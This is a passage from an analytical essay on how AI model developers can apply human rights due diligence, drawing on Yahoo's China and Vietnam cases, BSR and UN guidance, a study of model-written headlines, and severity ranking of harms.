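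Even without predicting Shi's email, an assessor could have seen that it was dangerous to store users' messages in China, where the authorities might demand them to pursue political offences. Yahoo China's own terms of service, which Shi accepted when he opened his account, prohibited users from "revealing state secrets" and "subverting state power", and warned that Yahoo would disclose user information if the law required it. Whoever wrote those terms knew which offences the authorities might pursue and that the company might have to help. Still, Yahoo was the first major US internet company in China, and it could be unfair to expect it to foresee everything that Microsoft and Google could learn from its mistakes.

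Yahoo's chief executive, Terry Semel, also argued in 2006 that the Chinese people were better off with a censored Yahoo than with none. The commentary to Principle 11 rules out offsetting harm with benefits in this way, and the argument leaves out the option of offering search in China while keeping email elsewhere. A better defence of Yahoo is that users might otherwise have moved to Chinese providers. In Li's case the Chinese company Sina also confirmed who owned an account, so a more cautious Yahoo would not necessarily have kept Li out of prison. But Yahoo would have avoided contributing to the conviction, and users might not have trusted a foreign brand to protect them when it could not. MacKinnon adds that nobody knows whether Shi understood where Yahoo kept his data.

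Yahoo had two later chances to reconsider. The 2002 notices showed its Beijing office that police were using the service to investigate political crimes, almost two years before the order about Shi. A rule requiring a new assessment after any new kind of government demand could have prompted Yahoo to move the data or warn its users in time. In August 2002, the month of the second notice about Wang, Yahoo instead signed a voluntary industry pledge to keep out information that might threaten state security.

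In 2005 Yahoo merged its Chinese business into Alibaba, a Chinese e-commerce company, in a deal that gave Yahoo a 40 per cent stake but only one of four board seats. Alibaba's chief executive, Jack Ma, said he would have done what Yahoo did in Shi's case, and later rejected moving user data abroad. Yahoo had given up day-to-day control of a service that still carried its name, so it could no longer decide alone how the service handled user data.

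### The settlement and the Human Rights Fund

Wang and his wife sued Yahoo in a US federal court in April 2007, and Shi joined them in June. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Yahoo! lawsuit (re China)* (2007) records that Yahoo asked the court to dismiss the case, partly because it involved the acts of a foreign state. On 31 October the court allowed the plaintiffs to seek some internal evidence first. A week later Yang and Callahan appeared before a congressional committee, whose chairman, Tom Lantos, told them, "morally you are pygmies". Yahoo announced a settlement on 13 November.

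*Depu et al v. Oath Holdings, Inc. et al* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2022) sets out the settlement terms. Yahoo paid $3.2 million to each of the two families. It also paid $17.3 million to the Laogai Research Foundation, a nonprofit run by the former political prisoner Harry Wu, to create the Yahoo Human Rights Fund. The agreement allowed three uses of this money: humanitarian and legal help for people imprisoned for expressing their views, settlement of further claims against Yahoo, and the foundation's running costs and educational work. An early draft capped the foundation's share at $500,000 a year, but the final version allowed $1 million. If Yahoo referred a claimant to the foundation, the fund also had to cover Yahoo's costs in any legal proceeding the claimant brought.

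These terms put the prisoners in competition with Yahoo and the foundation for the same money. The fund's board included a Yahoo lawyer, but in practice it did not review individual applications. In 2017 six dissidents sued Yahoo, the foundation and others, alleging that only $700,000 of the $17.3 million had gone to help jailed dissidents (Fortune, 2017). A judge dismissed the case in 2018, but the D.C. Circuit revived it on appeal in *He Depu v. Yahoo! Inc* (2020), and in 2022 the district court held that the 2007 agreement had created a charitable trust. Slashdot's *Yahoo Will Give Millions To a Settlement Fund For Chinese Dissidents*, which quotes a 2025 article in MIT Technology Review, gives the final settlement as $5.425 million, with at least $3 million for a new fund. It also reports that the foundation had spent less than $650,000 of the original fund, about 4 per cent, on direct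 help.

Yahoo paid the two families substantial compensation while Wang and Shi were still in prison. The six dissidents who sued in 2017 spent about eight years in litigation over whether the defendants had misused the fund's money. Compensation cannot give back years spent in prison, which is a strong reason to assess this kind of harm early.

### The Vietnam assessment

In spring 2008 Yahoo launched a Business and Human Rights Program, with a dedicated team, operating guidelines and human rights impact assessments. Harvard's Berkman Center, which was working with Yahoo and other companies on what became the Global Network Initiative, welcomed it as "an important first step" in *Yahoo! launches Business and Human Rights Program*. Michael Samway, the Yahoo lawyer who founded the programme, argued in an interview, *The Internet, Human Rights, and the Private Sector* (2014), that a company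 should study the implications for both users and local employees before deciding whether to open a business abroad. Once a company has staff in a country, it may endanger them if it disobeys the law to protect users.

Yahoo's *Our Approach* states that the company conducted the technology sector's first human rights impact assessment when it was considering how to expand in Vietnam. If that is right, Yahoo cannot have done one before its earlier entry into China.

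The danger in Vietnam was similar. Viet Tan's *Yahoo's Delicate Dance in Vietnam* (2009), a BusinessWeek article that the Vietnamese pro-democracy group reposted, cites a count of 30 people jailed for online dissent since 2002. More than 95 per cent of the country's 18 million internet users had Yahoo email or messaging, according to a study by Yahoo and the research firm TNS. Yahoo launched a Vietnamese-language blogging service in May 2008 and placed the servers for its Vietnamese-language services in Singapore. It also adapted its terms of service and legal structure to prepare for government demands. This was a considerable change from June 2007, when Yahoo's board opposed a shareholder resolution that, among other things, asked the company not to keep identifiable user data in countries that treat political speech as a crime. Only 15.2 per cent of shareholders voted for the resolution.

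Vietnam is a good example of an assessment at the right time, but the documents do not establish that the assessment led to the Singapore decision. Yahoo's account does not mention the servers, and the BusinessWeek article does not mention an assessment. After two congressional hearings and a lawsuit, Yahoo might well have kept the data out of Vietnam without any formal study, and Google had also avoided storing personal data on Vietnamese users. There is also too little evidence about the effect on users to say that the assessment kept anyone out of prison. Yahoo said in 2009 that the Vietnamese authorities had not yet asked it to cooperate with their new internet rules, so the safeguard was still untested.

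### The limits of keeping data abroad

Vietnam later made Yahoo's solution harder to copy. Trịnh (2024), in *Foreign Tech Companies in Vietnam*, explains that the 2018 Cybersecurity Law required foreign internet services to store user data in the country and open a local office. Under a softer 2022 decree, the government could order a foreign company to store data locally if it did not comply with requests to remove content or hand over user data. The company then had 12 months to obey and had to keep the data in Vietnam for at least 24 months. Trịnh reads the rule as a way to pressure companies into cooperating on censorship by threatening to require local storage.

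As of July 2024, most of the large foreign companies that Trịnh studied still kept sensitive user data abroad, and the Vietnamese authorities obtained little of it. Between 2015 and 2022, Facebook received 61 requests from Vietnam for user data and produced some data for 18 of them. The same companies consistently complied with more than 90 per cent of requests to remove content. In early 2020, local telecoms companies switched off or slowed Facebook's servers in Vietnam, which held copies of content to speed up access. Service returned to normal after Facebook agreed to censor more political posts. Keeping personal data abroad may therefore have protected users from identification, but it did not protect their freedom of expression.

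Moving data also places it under another government's law. Samway notes that in 2008 Yahoo challenged US national security orders for user data and lost. No location is safe for every user, though Human Rights Watch's advice to avoid countries with a record of prosecuting protected speech is sensible. A company can avoid part of the problem by collecting less data and deleting it sooner, because it cannot hand over data it does not have.

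### When a model developer should assess

Yahoo now publishes a list of events that lead to due diligence. The list includes entry into new markets, major legal or political changes in existing ones, new or updated products, new procedures for government demands, the use of relevant AI systems, and decisions about where to store data. Yahoo uses a short-form assessment for narrow questions and a long-form one when it identifies a potentially significant risk to users' rights.

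A model developer could use this as a template, with two changes. Yahoo's test for a long assessment refers to users, but the developer's test should cover all rightsholders, including a person whose face appears in an image someone else generates. The developer should also consider whether it can reverse the decision, because a modest risk may justify a long assessment if the next step is permanent. The table applies both changes to the main steps in a model's release.

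| Assess before | What the developer can still change | Suggested form |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing the training plan | Training data, languages covered, intended uses | Long for a new generation of models, short for routine updates |
| Internal use | Which staff and automated systems have access, and what the model can reach | Short, or long if the model can act outside the company |
| A new form of access, such as a programming interface | Safeguards, customer checks, terms of use | Long the first time, then short |
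| Entry into a new country | Data location, local hiring, features offered | Long where the state punishes peaceful speech |
| A major new capability, such as memory or image generation | Default settings, data retention, who receives it | Short, or long if severe harm is possible |
| A sale or partnership | Control over data and safeguards, conditions in the contract | Long if the developer would lose control of either |
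| Publication of weights | Whether to publish, and any change to the model itself | Long every time |

The developer should also reassess after events it did not plan, such as a new law on data storage or a kind of government demand it has not received before. Either can make an earlier assessment out of date even if the model has not changed.

Before training, nobody knows exactly what a model will be able to do, but the developer can already assess choices that will be hard to reverse. If it plans to train on private messages or medical records, for example, it can remove them from the dataset far more easily than from a finished model. If it expects to launch in a country where it has nobody who can test the model in the main local languages, it has time to find people. The developer can return to the assessment when it has test results.

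When a company uses a model internally, employees may give it other people's personal data, and a model that can send messages or run code may affect outsiders before any public launch. These risks are easy to overlook because no customer is involved. In a short assessment, the company can decide which data and systems the model may use.

A developer that releases updates every few weeks could not do a long assessment for each. The short form exists for this reason, but a developer could also use it to avoid the long one. To prevent this, the developer can write down in advance which answers on the short form require a long assessment, and have someone whose pay does not depend on the launch date decide whether one is needed.

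### Stored chats

Stored chatbot conversations are the closest modern parallel to Yahoo's stored email. If a developer links chats to accounts and keeps login records, the police could use an order almost identical to the one of 22 April 2004. A journalist in Shi's position might now ask a chatbot to summarise a secret directive, translate it and draft a message to an editor abroad. The chat record could reveal more than the email did, because it would include the drafts, the questions and perhaps the journalist's reasons for leaking the directive.

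Some chatbot features increase the risk. A memory function that carries facts from one conversation to the next may compile a profile of the user's politics, health or religion. A safety system that flags sensitive conversations could create a list useful to the police. A developer might add either feature for good reasons without noticing that it changes what a government can demand, so adding either one should prompt at least a short assessment.

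But a chatbot developer can also delete users' chats quickly, which an email provider mostly can't do. People expect an email service to keep their messages for years, and the recipient has a copy anyway. Many chats have no further use once the user has an answer, and there may be no copy outside the developer's systems. Quick deletion would therefore protect users more than it would with email, but the developer would lose material for investigating misuse and improving its models, and some laws may require it to keep records.

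Before it offers a chatbot in a new country, a developer should be able to answer these questions in writing:

- What does it store about each user and each conversation, for how long, and could it manage with less?
- In which countries are the data, the staff who can retrieve it and any partner that holds a copy?
- Which governments could compel any of them to hand it over, and for which offences?
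- Who decides on a demand, and will that person see the full order in a language they can read?
- What will users learn about all this before they type anything sensitive?

If the answers show that the police could use the chats to imprison people for peaceful speech, the developer can still keep the data elsewhere, store less of it, leave out the memory function or stay out of the country. After the first order arrives, it may be able to protect future users in these ways, but probably not the person the order is about.

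## Identifying and ranking the rights at risk from a model

The Yahoo cases concerned two rights, privacy and freedom of expression. A general-purpose model can affect many more, because people use the same system for homework, medical questions, hiring, benefit claims and crime. The developer therefore needs to identify the possible harms from the model, and which rights and people each would affect, so that it can rank them and decide which to deal with first.

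### From the list of rights to a map of harms

The assessor begins with the full list of rights and asks whether the model could affect each one. Principle 12 sets the minimum list. BSR used a longer one in its 2025 assessment of generative AI, adding the treaties on racial discrimination, women's rights, torture, migrant workers, disability and children. Working through every right takes longer than starting from familiar AI dangers, but it catches harms that nobody on the team has thought of. For example, a safety team might never connect a chatbot with the right to a fair trial, but an assessor working through the 1966 covenant on civil and political rights will reach that right at Article 14 and have to ask whether police officers, lawyers or judges will use the model.

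For each right, the assessor then looks for ways in which the model could lead to harm:

- Whose information is in the training data, and which languages and groups are missing from it?
- What can the model do for a person who wants to hurt somebody, such as produce a realistic image or working code?
- Which ordinary answers could be false or biased even though nobody intends harm?
- Who will rely on the answers, and for what decisions?

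BSR's hypothetical example involves all of these except deliberate misuse. Companies that assemble training data include some Standard Arabic but little Palestinian Arabic. The model's developer tests it in English, European languages and Standard Arabic. A second company builds a chatbot on the model and advertises it as intelligent in any language. Public bodies then use the chatbot to advise people on health insurance and benefits without testing it in the local dialect. Applicants get wrong instructions and wait longer for help they are entitled to. The map shows discrimination by language that began with the choice of training text, a problem the developer could have noticed before release. An assessor who looked only at the final conversation would record just an inaccurate answer.

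Harm to one right often leads to harm to another. If a chatbot reveals somebody's address, it violates their privacy, and anyone who uses the address to attack them also harms their right to security or life. Harms can also build up over time. BSR notes that one stereotyped picture of a woman does little damage, but an image generator that consistently produces such pictures could contribute to a rise in violence against women. BSR also describes a user who asks a chatbot for harmless-looking pieces of code and assembles them into a malicious program elsewhere. Testing one answer at a time would miss both problems.

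Each entry on the map should name the right, the people at risk and the sequence of events that would harm them. An engineer can test for, and perhaps prevent, "a violent former partner uses the model to work out where a woman lives from the background of her photographs", but "privacy risk" is too vague to act on.

### The UN taxonomy and BSR's six groups

Two published lists can help a developer check its map of the rights at risk. The first is the *Taxonomy of Human Rights Risks Connected to Generative AI* from the B-Tech Project, the UN human rights office's programme on technology companies. It sorts the harms from developing, deploying and using generative AI by the right they affect, under headings such as privacy, work and the rights of the child. It supplements a longer paper on applying the Guiding Principles to generative AI. Because the taxonomy covers the whole technology, a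 developer still has to find out which of the harms its own release could cause.

BSR worked with the B-Tech Project on the taxonomy and partly based its own assessment on it, so agreement between the two is weak evidence that either is complete. BSR sorted the main risks into six groups, choosing rights that common features of generative AI are likely to affect in any setting. The last column gives examples of people who may never use the product.

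| BSR's group | What the right protects | A person at risk who may not use the model |
|---|---|---|
| Equality and non-discrimination | Freedom from different treatment because of race, sex, language, religion or similar | A job applicant whom a screening tool marks down because of her name |
| Access to information | Access to information of public interest from a variety of sources | A newspaper reader who sees a false headline that a model wrote |
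| Privacy | Control over information about oneself and who may have it | A man whose address appears in the training data and then in an answer |
| Economic, social and cultural rights | Work, an adequate standard of living, property and similar interests | An illustrator who loses commissions to image generators |
| Bodily integrity | Freedom from physical acts without consent | A woman attacked by someone whom a model helped to find her |
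| Freedom of thought and opinion | Freedom to hold and change opinions without interference | A voter whose news feed fills with persuasive text from automated accounts |

The fair trial example above would fit awkwardly in any of the six, and BSR warns that particular uses may affect rights outside them. These are good reasons for an assessor to draw the map first and then check it against such lists.

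BSR drew on desk research, interviews, and its own unpublished assessments of generative AI products over the previous two years. It interviewed people at every stage of the industry, from data suppliers to companies that put products before users, as well as researchers and civil society groups. The unpublished assessments are probably the most valuable source, since few outsiders see products before launch, but readers cannot check them. BSR also thanks individual staff at OpenAI and Google for their input, which does not discredit the findings but gives developers a reason not to treat them as an outside judgment of the industry.

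BSR acknowledges that its assessment could conclude little about severity. It could roughly estimate scope from usage figures, but billions of people may be affected, and scope was "very large" for almost any harm, which does not help to rank them. Scale and remediability were even harder to estimate because they depend on the setting. BSR found likelihood less informative for a whole industry than for a single product, though it considered it certain that some people would try to misuse generative AI. It therefore applied the criteria only at a high level.

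A developer preparing one release can be more precise because it knows which languages and features it will offer, which countries it will enter, and how people used the previous model. It can estimate how many conversations concern medicine or immigration, and look at a sample of what went wrong.

### Finding the people most exposed

BSR looks for four kinds of vulnerable groups: people who face discriminatory laws, people who face social prejudice, people disadvantaged by practical circumstances such as poverty or disability, and people who need to stay hidden, such as undocumented migrants and victims of sexual assault. People in the last group may not complain when something goes wrong. The groups differ by place and product. A feature that recognises faces might be a small convenience in one country but seriously endanger protesters in another. BSR advises extra care in places with armed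 conflict or tense elections.

Product teams tend to think first of users, because users appear in their data and send them feedback. Amnesty International's *Violations in the Shell* (2026) is a useful corrective. Amnesty examines how developers collect and process training data, and most of the people it discusses have no account with the developer:

- people whose posts, photographs or art developers collected from the web without their knowledge or consent
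- communities near data centres, which use large amounts of energy and water
- women and children whose likenesses appear in sexual images
- speakers of less common languages, whose posts a social media company may wrongly remove because a model mistranslated them

BSR excluded suppliers of hardware and infrastructure, so a developer that relied on BSR alone could overlook risks to people living beside a data centre.

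Besides identifying these groups, Amnesty concludes that stand-alone products such as chatbots and image generators are incompatible with the right to privacy if they depend on unlawful scraping, and it calls for a ban on them. Developers dispute that the scraping is unlawful. Amnesty based its analysis on existing research, press reports and product documents, so it is a better guide to who may be harmed than to how often. A developer can use the list of groups without accepting the ban, but would still have to answer Amnesty's argument that collecting data on this scale is a choice, since smaller, specialised models can often do without it.

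### Whom to consult when billions are affected

Principle 18 calls for "meaningful consultation" suited to the size of the company and the nature of its operations. No company can consult everyone a widely used model may affect, and the principle does not require it, so the difficult part is choosing the right people.

Large user surveys are good for learning about common, moderate harms, but they often miss severe harms to small groups. Suppose a product has 100 million users, of whom 200 are dissidents the police would like to identify. A random survey of 10,000 users would have about a one in fifty chance of including any of them. To learn about severe harms to small groups, the developer should take the most serious entries in its draft map and look for people who have lived through something similar.

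Direct conversation matters because companies misjudge what people care about. The United Nations guide gives the example of land that an indigenous community neither farms nor builds on. A company may think damage to it is minor and easy to compensate, while the community may regard the land as central to its beliefs. A developer could make the same mistake with recordings of a language with few speakers, which its engineers see as useful training data but which may include songs that the speakers consider private to one family.

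If direct contact is impossible or would endanger people, the developer can consult a proxy, such as a human rights defender or a civil society organisation that can legitimately convey the views of the people at risk. A good proxy is in regular contact with those people and does not depend on the developer for money. An interview in which a language model plays the part of a refugee meets neither condition. The UN guide accepts that small companies may be unable to afford direct consultation. A frontier developer cannot easily claim this, although it may have good security reasons for not contacting dissidents itself.

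BSR's assessment relied on proxies for affected people, mainly academics, specialists and digital rights organisations, which was reasonable for a study of an entire industry. But BSR notes that practitioners generally reserve the term "human rights impact assessment" for studies that include direct engagement with affected people, and call less direct studies "human rights assessments". A reader can apply the same distinction to a developer's report by checking whether the developer engaged directly with affected people.

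Consultation can fail even if the developer invites the right people. The UN guide lists barriers of language, culture and gender, and differences in power that stop people from speaking openly. Members of a group may disagree, so a single spokesperson may misrepresent the group. Where people distrust the company, a neutral facilitator can help. The guide also advises companies against leaving the whole conversation to outside consultants, because then the staff who make decisions never hear from anyone at risk.

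Consultation before a model release also raises problems of secrecy and timing. Developers rarely want outsiders to know about an unreleased product, so they may ask general questions about "AI" and receive general answers. They could instead show participants the relevant feature under a confidentiality agreement, as long as it leaves participants free to speak about the harm they expect. If the meeting is a week before launch, the developer will have no time to change anything important. The developer should record what participants said and what it changed as a result. An entry explaining why it rejected a suggestion is more informative than a list of the organisations that attended.

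### Turning a right into a measurement

Consultation can identify a harm but not how often a model produces the behaviour that causes it. Raman and colleagues propose a three-stage method for measuring this. The evaluator first picks a setting and a task within it that could affect people's rights, then defines the bad behaviour and designs measurements of it. Finally, the evaluator interprets the results in terms of particular rights, using scale, scope, likelihood and remediability.

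The researchers chose headline writing for their trial on political journalism. Newsrooms already used models for this, and many readers see a headline without opening the article. The researchers collected 14 news articles about Trump's false claim that Haitian immigrants were eating pets. Six came from US national outlets, four from international ones, three from local papers in Ohio and one from *The Haitian Times*. They gave each article to five models and asked for a headline using 12 prompts, some of which requested a "factual, informative" or "clear, unbiased" one.

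To assess access to information, the researchers sorted the headlines by whether they called the claim false, implied that it was doubtful, or left it uncorrected, which they treated as the most serious. To capture harm to a particular group, they also counted how many uncorrected headlines mentioned that the immigrants were Haitian. Two of the researchers labelled 120 generated headlines and the 14 originals by hand, and a keyword-matching program labelled the full set.

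Overall, 53.3 per cent of the headlines explicitly corrected the claim, 28.2 per cent did so implicitly, and 18.5 per cent did not correct it. The last column of the table is the product of the two columns before it, and gives the share of all headlines that both left the claim uncorrected and named the ethnic group.

| Model | Explicitly corrected | Uncorrected | Uncorrected headlines naming the ethnic group | All headlines that did both |
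|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65.8% | 13.8% | 72.8% | 10.0% |
| GPT-4o | 56.3% | 12.8% | 51.9% | 6.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 50.0% | 17.7% | 71.8% | 12.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 48.2% | 24.8% | 69.1% | 17.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 46.3% | 23.3% | 62.9% | 14.7% |

Raman and colleagues single out Claude for correcting the claim most often, but express concern that its uncorrected headlines named Haitians more often than any other model's. However, Claude left few headlines uncorrected, so only GPT-4o had a smaller share of headlines that both left the claim uncorrected and named Haitians (last column). GPT-4o also had the fewest uncorrected headlines. A developer comparing two versions of a model could reach opposite conclusions depending on which of these columns it reported.

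For freedom of thought, the researchers placed each headline on a scale from left to right by comparing its wording with examples of partisan coverage. They then checked whether the model had shifted the original headline's slant. The models significantly strengthened the slant in 3.0 per cent of cases and significantly reversed it in 0.2 per cent. Gemini strengthened it most often, in 5.8 per cent of cases, and Claude least often, in 0.5 per cent. All five models mentioned ethnicity much more often than the original headlines did.

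The final ratings required considerable judgement. The researchers rated the likelihood of harm as medium for access to information and high for freedom of thought. They based the high rating partly on the frequent references to ethnicity, although changes of political slant were rare. No fixed threshold connects a percentage to "medium" or "high", so another team could accept every measurement and still choose different ratings.

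The measurements are also too imprecise for small differences between models to mean much. The keyword program agreed with the human labels only about 79 per cent of the time, while the best and worst models differed by 12 percentage points in their share of uncorrected headlines. Some headlines counted as uncorrected were harmless, including one that reported a mayor's comments about managing a growing Haitian population without repeating the claim about pets.

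The trial covered one task and one event, in English, and newer models have replaced the ones it tested. It also did not measure whether readers believed the headlines, whether editors would have published them, or whether anyone treated Haitians worse as a result. Raman and colleagues accept that their results do not transfer easily to medicine or law, and they warn that a company could use such numbers as a public relations exercise. The method is still worth copying for the most serious entries on the map, because the developer has to specify exactly which behaviour it fears and can then check whether a safeguard makes that behaviour less common.

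### The severity test

The developer now has a list of harms and some evidence about each, but limited time before release. Under Principle 24, it should begin with the most severe. Severity is judged by scale, scope and remediability. Scale is how serious the harm is for the victim, scope is the number of people it reaches, and remediability is how far the victim can be restored to their earlier position. According to the United Nations guide, money counts towards remediability only if it can restore the victim to that position, as it can after a theft of savings. A harm can be severe on one criterion alone, and severity is relative to the other harms the company has found.

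Likelihood has a smaller role than in ordinary risk management, where an analyst might multiply the size of a loss by its probability. Under the UN guide, a low probability cannot by itself justify giving a severe harm lower priority. Practitioners do not always follow this rule. BSR says the UN test puts the "most severe and likely" harms first, but *Guiding Principle 24* mentions only severity and the risk that delay would make a harm impossible to remedy. Including likelihood in the test can reverse the order in which two harms are ranked.

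Suppose a new chatbot will reach 100 million people. Risk A is that it gives 5 per cent of them a minor, easily corrected error, such as a wrong opening time. Risk B is a 10 per cent chance that a flaw in how it stores chats exposes 200 dissidents to imprisonment.

Risk A ranks first by expected victims. It has 5 million (5 per cent of 100 million people), which is 250,000 times as many as Risk B's 20 (10 per cent of 200).

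Risk B ranks first by severity. Risk A affects far more people, but each suffers a brief inconvenience and can put it right. The dissidents would lose years in prison that nobody could give back. Delaying a fix would also do more harm under Risk B. The developer can correct opening times after launch with little lasting harm, but fixing the storage system after the arrests would be too late for the people in prison.

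Counting victims is a crude way to calculate expected harm. A careful analyst would give imprisonment more weight than a wrong opening time. If one imprisonment is more than 250,000 times as bad as one minor error, the weighted calculation also ranks Risk B first. But the analyst then has to defend that weight, and the result depends on the probability. The table varies the invented figures to show where the two methods give different rankings.

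| Change to the example | Expected victims, A | Expected victims, B | First by count | First by severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 million | 20 | A | B |
| The chance of Risk B falls to 1% | 5 million | 2 | A | B |
| The chatbot reaches 1 billion people, with the same 200 dissidents | 50 million | 20 | A | B |
| The errors under Risk A include wrong drug doses that permanently injure 500 people | 5 million, including 500 injured | 20 | A | The injuries, then B |
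| Under Risk B, police question the dissidents but release them | 5 million | 20 | A | Uncertain until the developer learns what questioning leads to |

In the second row, an analyst using weights would need to rate one imprisonment as at least 2.5 million times as bad as a minor error to keep Risk B in first place. The severity test gives the same order without such a figure. The test can still mislead, as in the fourth row, if the developer describes Risk A as "minor errors", because the average hides 500 people with permanent injuries. The developer should list the dangerous medical answers as a separate harm, which would rank above Risk B because it is comparably grave, cannot be undone and reaches more people. The final row shows why ranking depends on consultation, since only people who know the country can say whether questioning usually has no further consequences or leads to people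 losing their jobs and passports.

The ranking determines which risks the developer addresses first, and it applies only when the developer cannot address them all at once. The developer still has to address Risk A, and according to the UN guide, minor harms can become severe if a company neglects them. In a large company, one team could correct the opening times while another repairs the storage system. The order matters when both fixes need the same engineers, or when one of them would delay the launch. Consultants who studied Facebook in Myanmar presented their ranking as a severity table, which a later section examines.

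### Comparison with thresholds for catastrophic risk

Developers usually reason differently about catastrophes, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon. In principle, a developer decides what probability of disaster it will accept and adds safeguards until its estimate falls below that level. Nobody can measure that probability directly, so developers usually set thresholds on things they can test, such as whether a model substantially helps a novice make the weapon. A model that crosses the threshold needs stronger protection before release.

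These cases threaten the right to life, so the severity test applies to them too. A pandemic that kills millions of people is as severe as any harm on the map and would rank at or near the top. The two methods often produce the same top priorities, but they fail in different ways.

The severity test handles very small probabilities badly. If a release carries a one-in-a-million chance of killing 50 million people, or 50 expected deaths, the test ranks that risk first. It would still rank it first at one in a trillion, when the expected number of deaths is 0.00005. The UN guide gives no probability below which a company may prioritize other risks, so an assessor could fill the top of the list with disasters that will almost certainly never happen. The test also sets no standard for how much protection is enough. A developer that ranks biological weapons first still needs to know whether its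 filter stops nine attempts in ten or all but one in a million. Consultation is also less helpful, because anyone could be a victim of a future pandemic.

Thresholds are poorly suited to harms that affect small groups. If a company sets its threshold at thousands of deaths, a model could ruin the lives of 200 dissidents by helping to put them in prison and still fall far below it. The company's documents might not mention them. The probability estimates are also weak because there is no record of past AI catastrophes to base them on. A small change in assumptions can move an estimate from one side of the threshold to the other, and the company that wants to release the model usually makes the estimate and sets the threshold.

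A developer should use severity to choose which harms to list and how to rank them, as long as somebody can describe a plausible sequence of events for each. Probability is more useful for choosing between safeguards, deciding when a safeguard is strong enough, and comparing harms of similar severity. This gives probability more influence than a strict reading of the UN text would allow, but it does not let the developer discount a grave harm to a few people for being unlikely.

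### When rights conflict

A safeguard that protects one right may restrict another. Human rights law has no general ranking of rights, so the developer cannot resolve such a conflict by declaring privacy more important than free expression. Most rights allow limits in some circumstances, though a few, such as freedom from torture, allow none. BSR's counterbalancing method, introduced earlier, applies the tests of legitimacy, necessity, proportionality and non-discrimination to these conflicts.

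Suppose a developer is considering whether to make a model refuse all requests to identify people in photographs. Journalists could use the model to name the officials present at a massacre, which serves access to information, but stalkers could use it to find women who have moved away from them, which threatens privacy and physical safety.

A restriction on a model must address a precisely defined threat and have a legitimate purpose, such as protecting people from stalkers rather than avoiding bad press. It must also be necessary. If the model could refuse to identify private individuals while still naming senior officials acting in public, a total ban on identifying people would go further than it needs to. If tests show that stalkers can easily get around the narrower rule, the case for a total ban becomes stronger.

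A proportionate safeguard is the least intrusive one that works. The severity ranking helps identify it, since a risk of murder can justify a broader refusal than a risk of embarrassment. BSR notes that general safeguards can easily be too broad, because the right response depends on the setting. A chatbot for schoolchildren should not produce a death threat, but a novelist may need one for a character. A filter against toxic language can also obstruct researchers who study hate speech.

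Non-discrimination requires the developer to check who bears the burden of the restriction. A filter may work well in English but refuse harmless requests in Amharic or Burmese, so the developer should compare its error rates across languages before launch. Amnesty International's concern about mistranslated posts is a reason to expect such errors.

If the developer still cannot protect both rights in full, BSR advises it to look for another way to serve the purpose behind the right it is restricting. For the photographs, the model could refuse to name anyone but help journalists establish where and when the picture was taken. The developer should record the alternatives it rejected and why, since outsiders need to know what else was possible to judge whether a restriction was necessary.

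## How responsible the developer is and what influence it has

Once a developer has ranked the harms from a model, it needs to work out its responsibility to the people each harm would affect. That responsibility depends on whether the developer would cause the harm, contribute to it or only be linked to it. How much the developer can do about the harm depends on its leverage over customers, users and governments.

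### What each form of involvement requires

BSR's *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Risk Mitigation* (2025) gives an AI example of each form. A security company that builds a surveillance tool and uses it on political dissidents *causes* the harm to their privacy, so it has to stop and provide them with a remedy.

A data supplier that knowingly sells a developer large amounts of discriminatory text *contributes* to the discrimination that follows. The supplier has to stop selling the text. The developer may already have trained a model on it, so the supplier should also press the developer to correct the model. It should also help provide remedy for the people harmed.

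If the people behind a disinformation campaign had to jailbreak a well-protected chatbot, using deceptive prompts to bypass its safeguards, the developer is only *linked* to the campaign. It should use its leverage, for example by closing their accounts.

A company owes remedy if it contributed to a harm but not if it was only linked to it, so a developer judging its own involvement has a financial reason to say it was only linked. The distinction matters less before release, because a developer should take preventive action whether it would cause the harm, contribute to it or only be linked to it.

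### How a link becomes a contribution

BSR lists three factors, drawn from a paper by the UN's B-Tech Project, that suggest a company has contributed to a harm. The company may have made the harm easier, for instance by customising a product in a way that invites misuse. It may have encouraged the harm through its design or marketing. Its due diligence may also have been poor. A company that knew or should have known about a harm and did nothing "may find itself in a situation of contribution".

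Suppose stalkers discover in March that a model can work out where a woman lives from her holiday photographs. The developer had tested for this but missed the method they used, so it is linked to the first attacks. In April a women's refuge sends the developer the prompts. If the developer blocks them within days, it remains linked to the attacks and no more. If the prompts still work in September, anyone attacked over the summer has a good argument that the developer contributed to the harm. The next section examines how BSR classified Facebook's involvement in Myanmar, which raised a similar question.

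The words "should have known" matter because without them a developer that never tested its model would have less responsibility than one that did. A more workable test than general knowledge of misuse, or having made the harm possible, is whether the developer had specific information about the harm and a reasonable fix that it did not use. Every large developer knows that some users will misuse its model, so a test of general knowledge would turn every link into a contribution. Any capable model makes harm possible, including the jailbroken chatbot that BSR classes as linked. The developer should record when it learned of each harm, what it could have done, and what it did, so that others can check its answer.

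### A harmful answer from the developer's own chatbot

Suppose an employer asks a chatbot about a job applicant, and the model falsely replies that he went to prison for fraud. The employer rejects him.

The developer arguably *caused* the harm, because it chose the training data, trained the model, ran it on its own servers and delivered the false sentence in reply to an ordinary question. But the sentence alone did not deprive the applicant of the job. The employer believed it without checking, so one can also argue that the developer *contributed* to a harm the two companies produced together. The view that the developer was only *linked* to the harm is hard to defend, because nobody attacked or tricked the system. It would fit better if a rival for the job had manipulated the chatbot into making the accusation. The choice between cause and contribution matters little to the applicant,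 because the developer owes him a remedy either way.

The argument that the developer caused the harm depends on the premise that a model's output is the developer's own act. A user's post generally isn't the social media platform's own act. If a user posts that the applicant is a fraudster, the user wrote the accusation, and the platform stored it and perhaps promoted it. In the chatbot case, no human wrote the accusation. The developer's system generated it, and the employer had not known it, intended it or asked for it.

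A developer can cause harm even though none of its employees chose the sentence, because BSR's definition of cause includes failures to act. A factory that pollutes a well likewise does not choose who drinks from it. But the user's prompt also shapes every answer, so the best guide to the developer's responsibility is probably who supplied the harmful content. If a user types out a false accusation and asks the model to improve the grammar, the user is much closer to being its author, and the developer's position resembles a platform's. If the model supplied the accusation, the output is much more like the developer's own conduct.

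The majority in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), discussed below, took a related view, treating the limits that Anthropic trains into its Claude models as a way the company controls what they do. The case concerned military procurement and does not settle who is responsible for a harmful answer. Still, a developer that presents its model's refusals as company policy will find it awkward to deny responsibility for the model's other answers.

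### Harm through a customer's product

BSR's hypothetical benefits chatbot from the previous section, which gives people wrong instructions in Palestinian Arabic, is a good test of this pathway.

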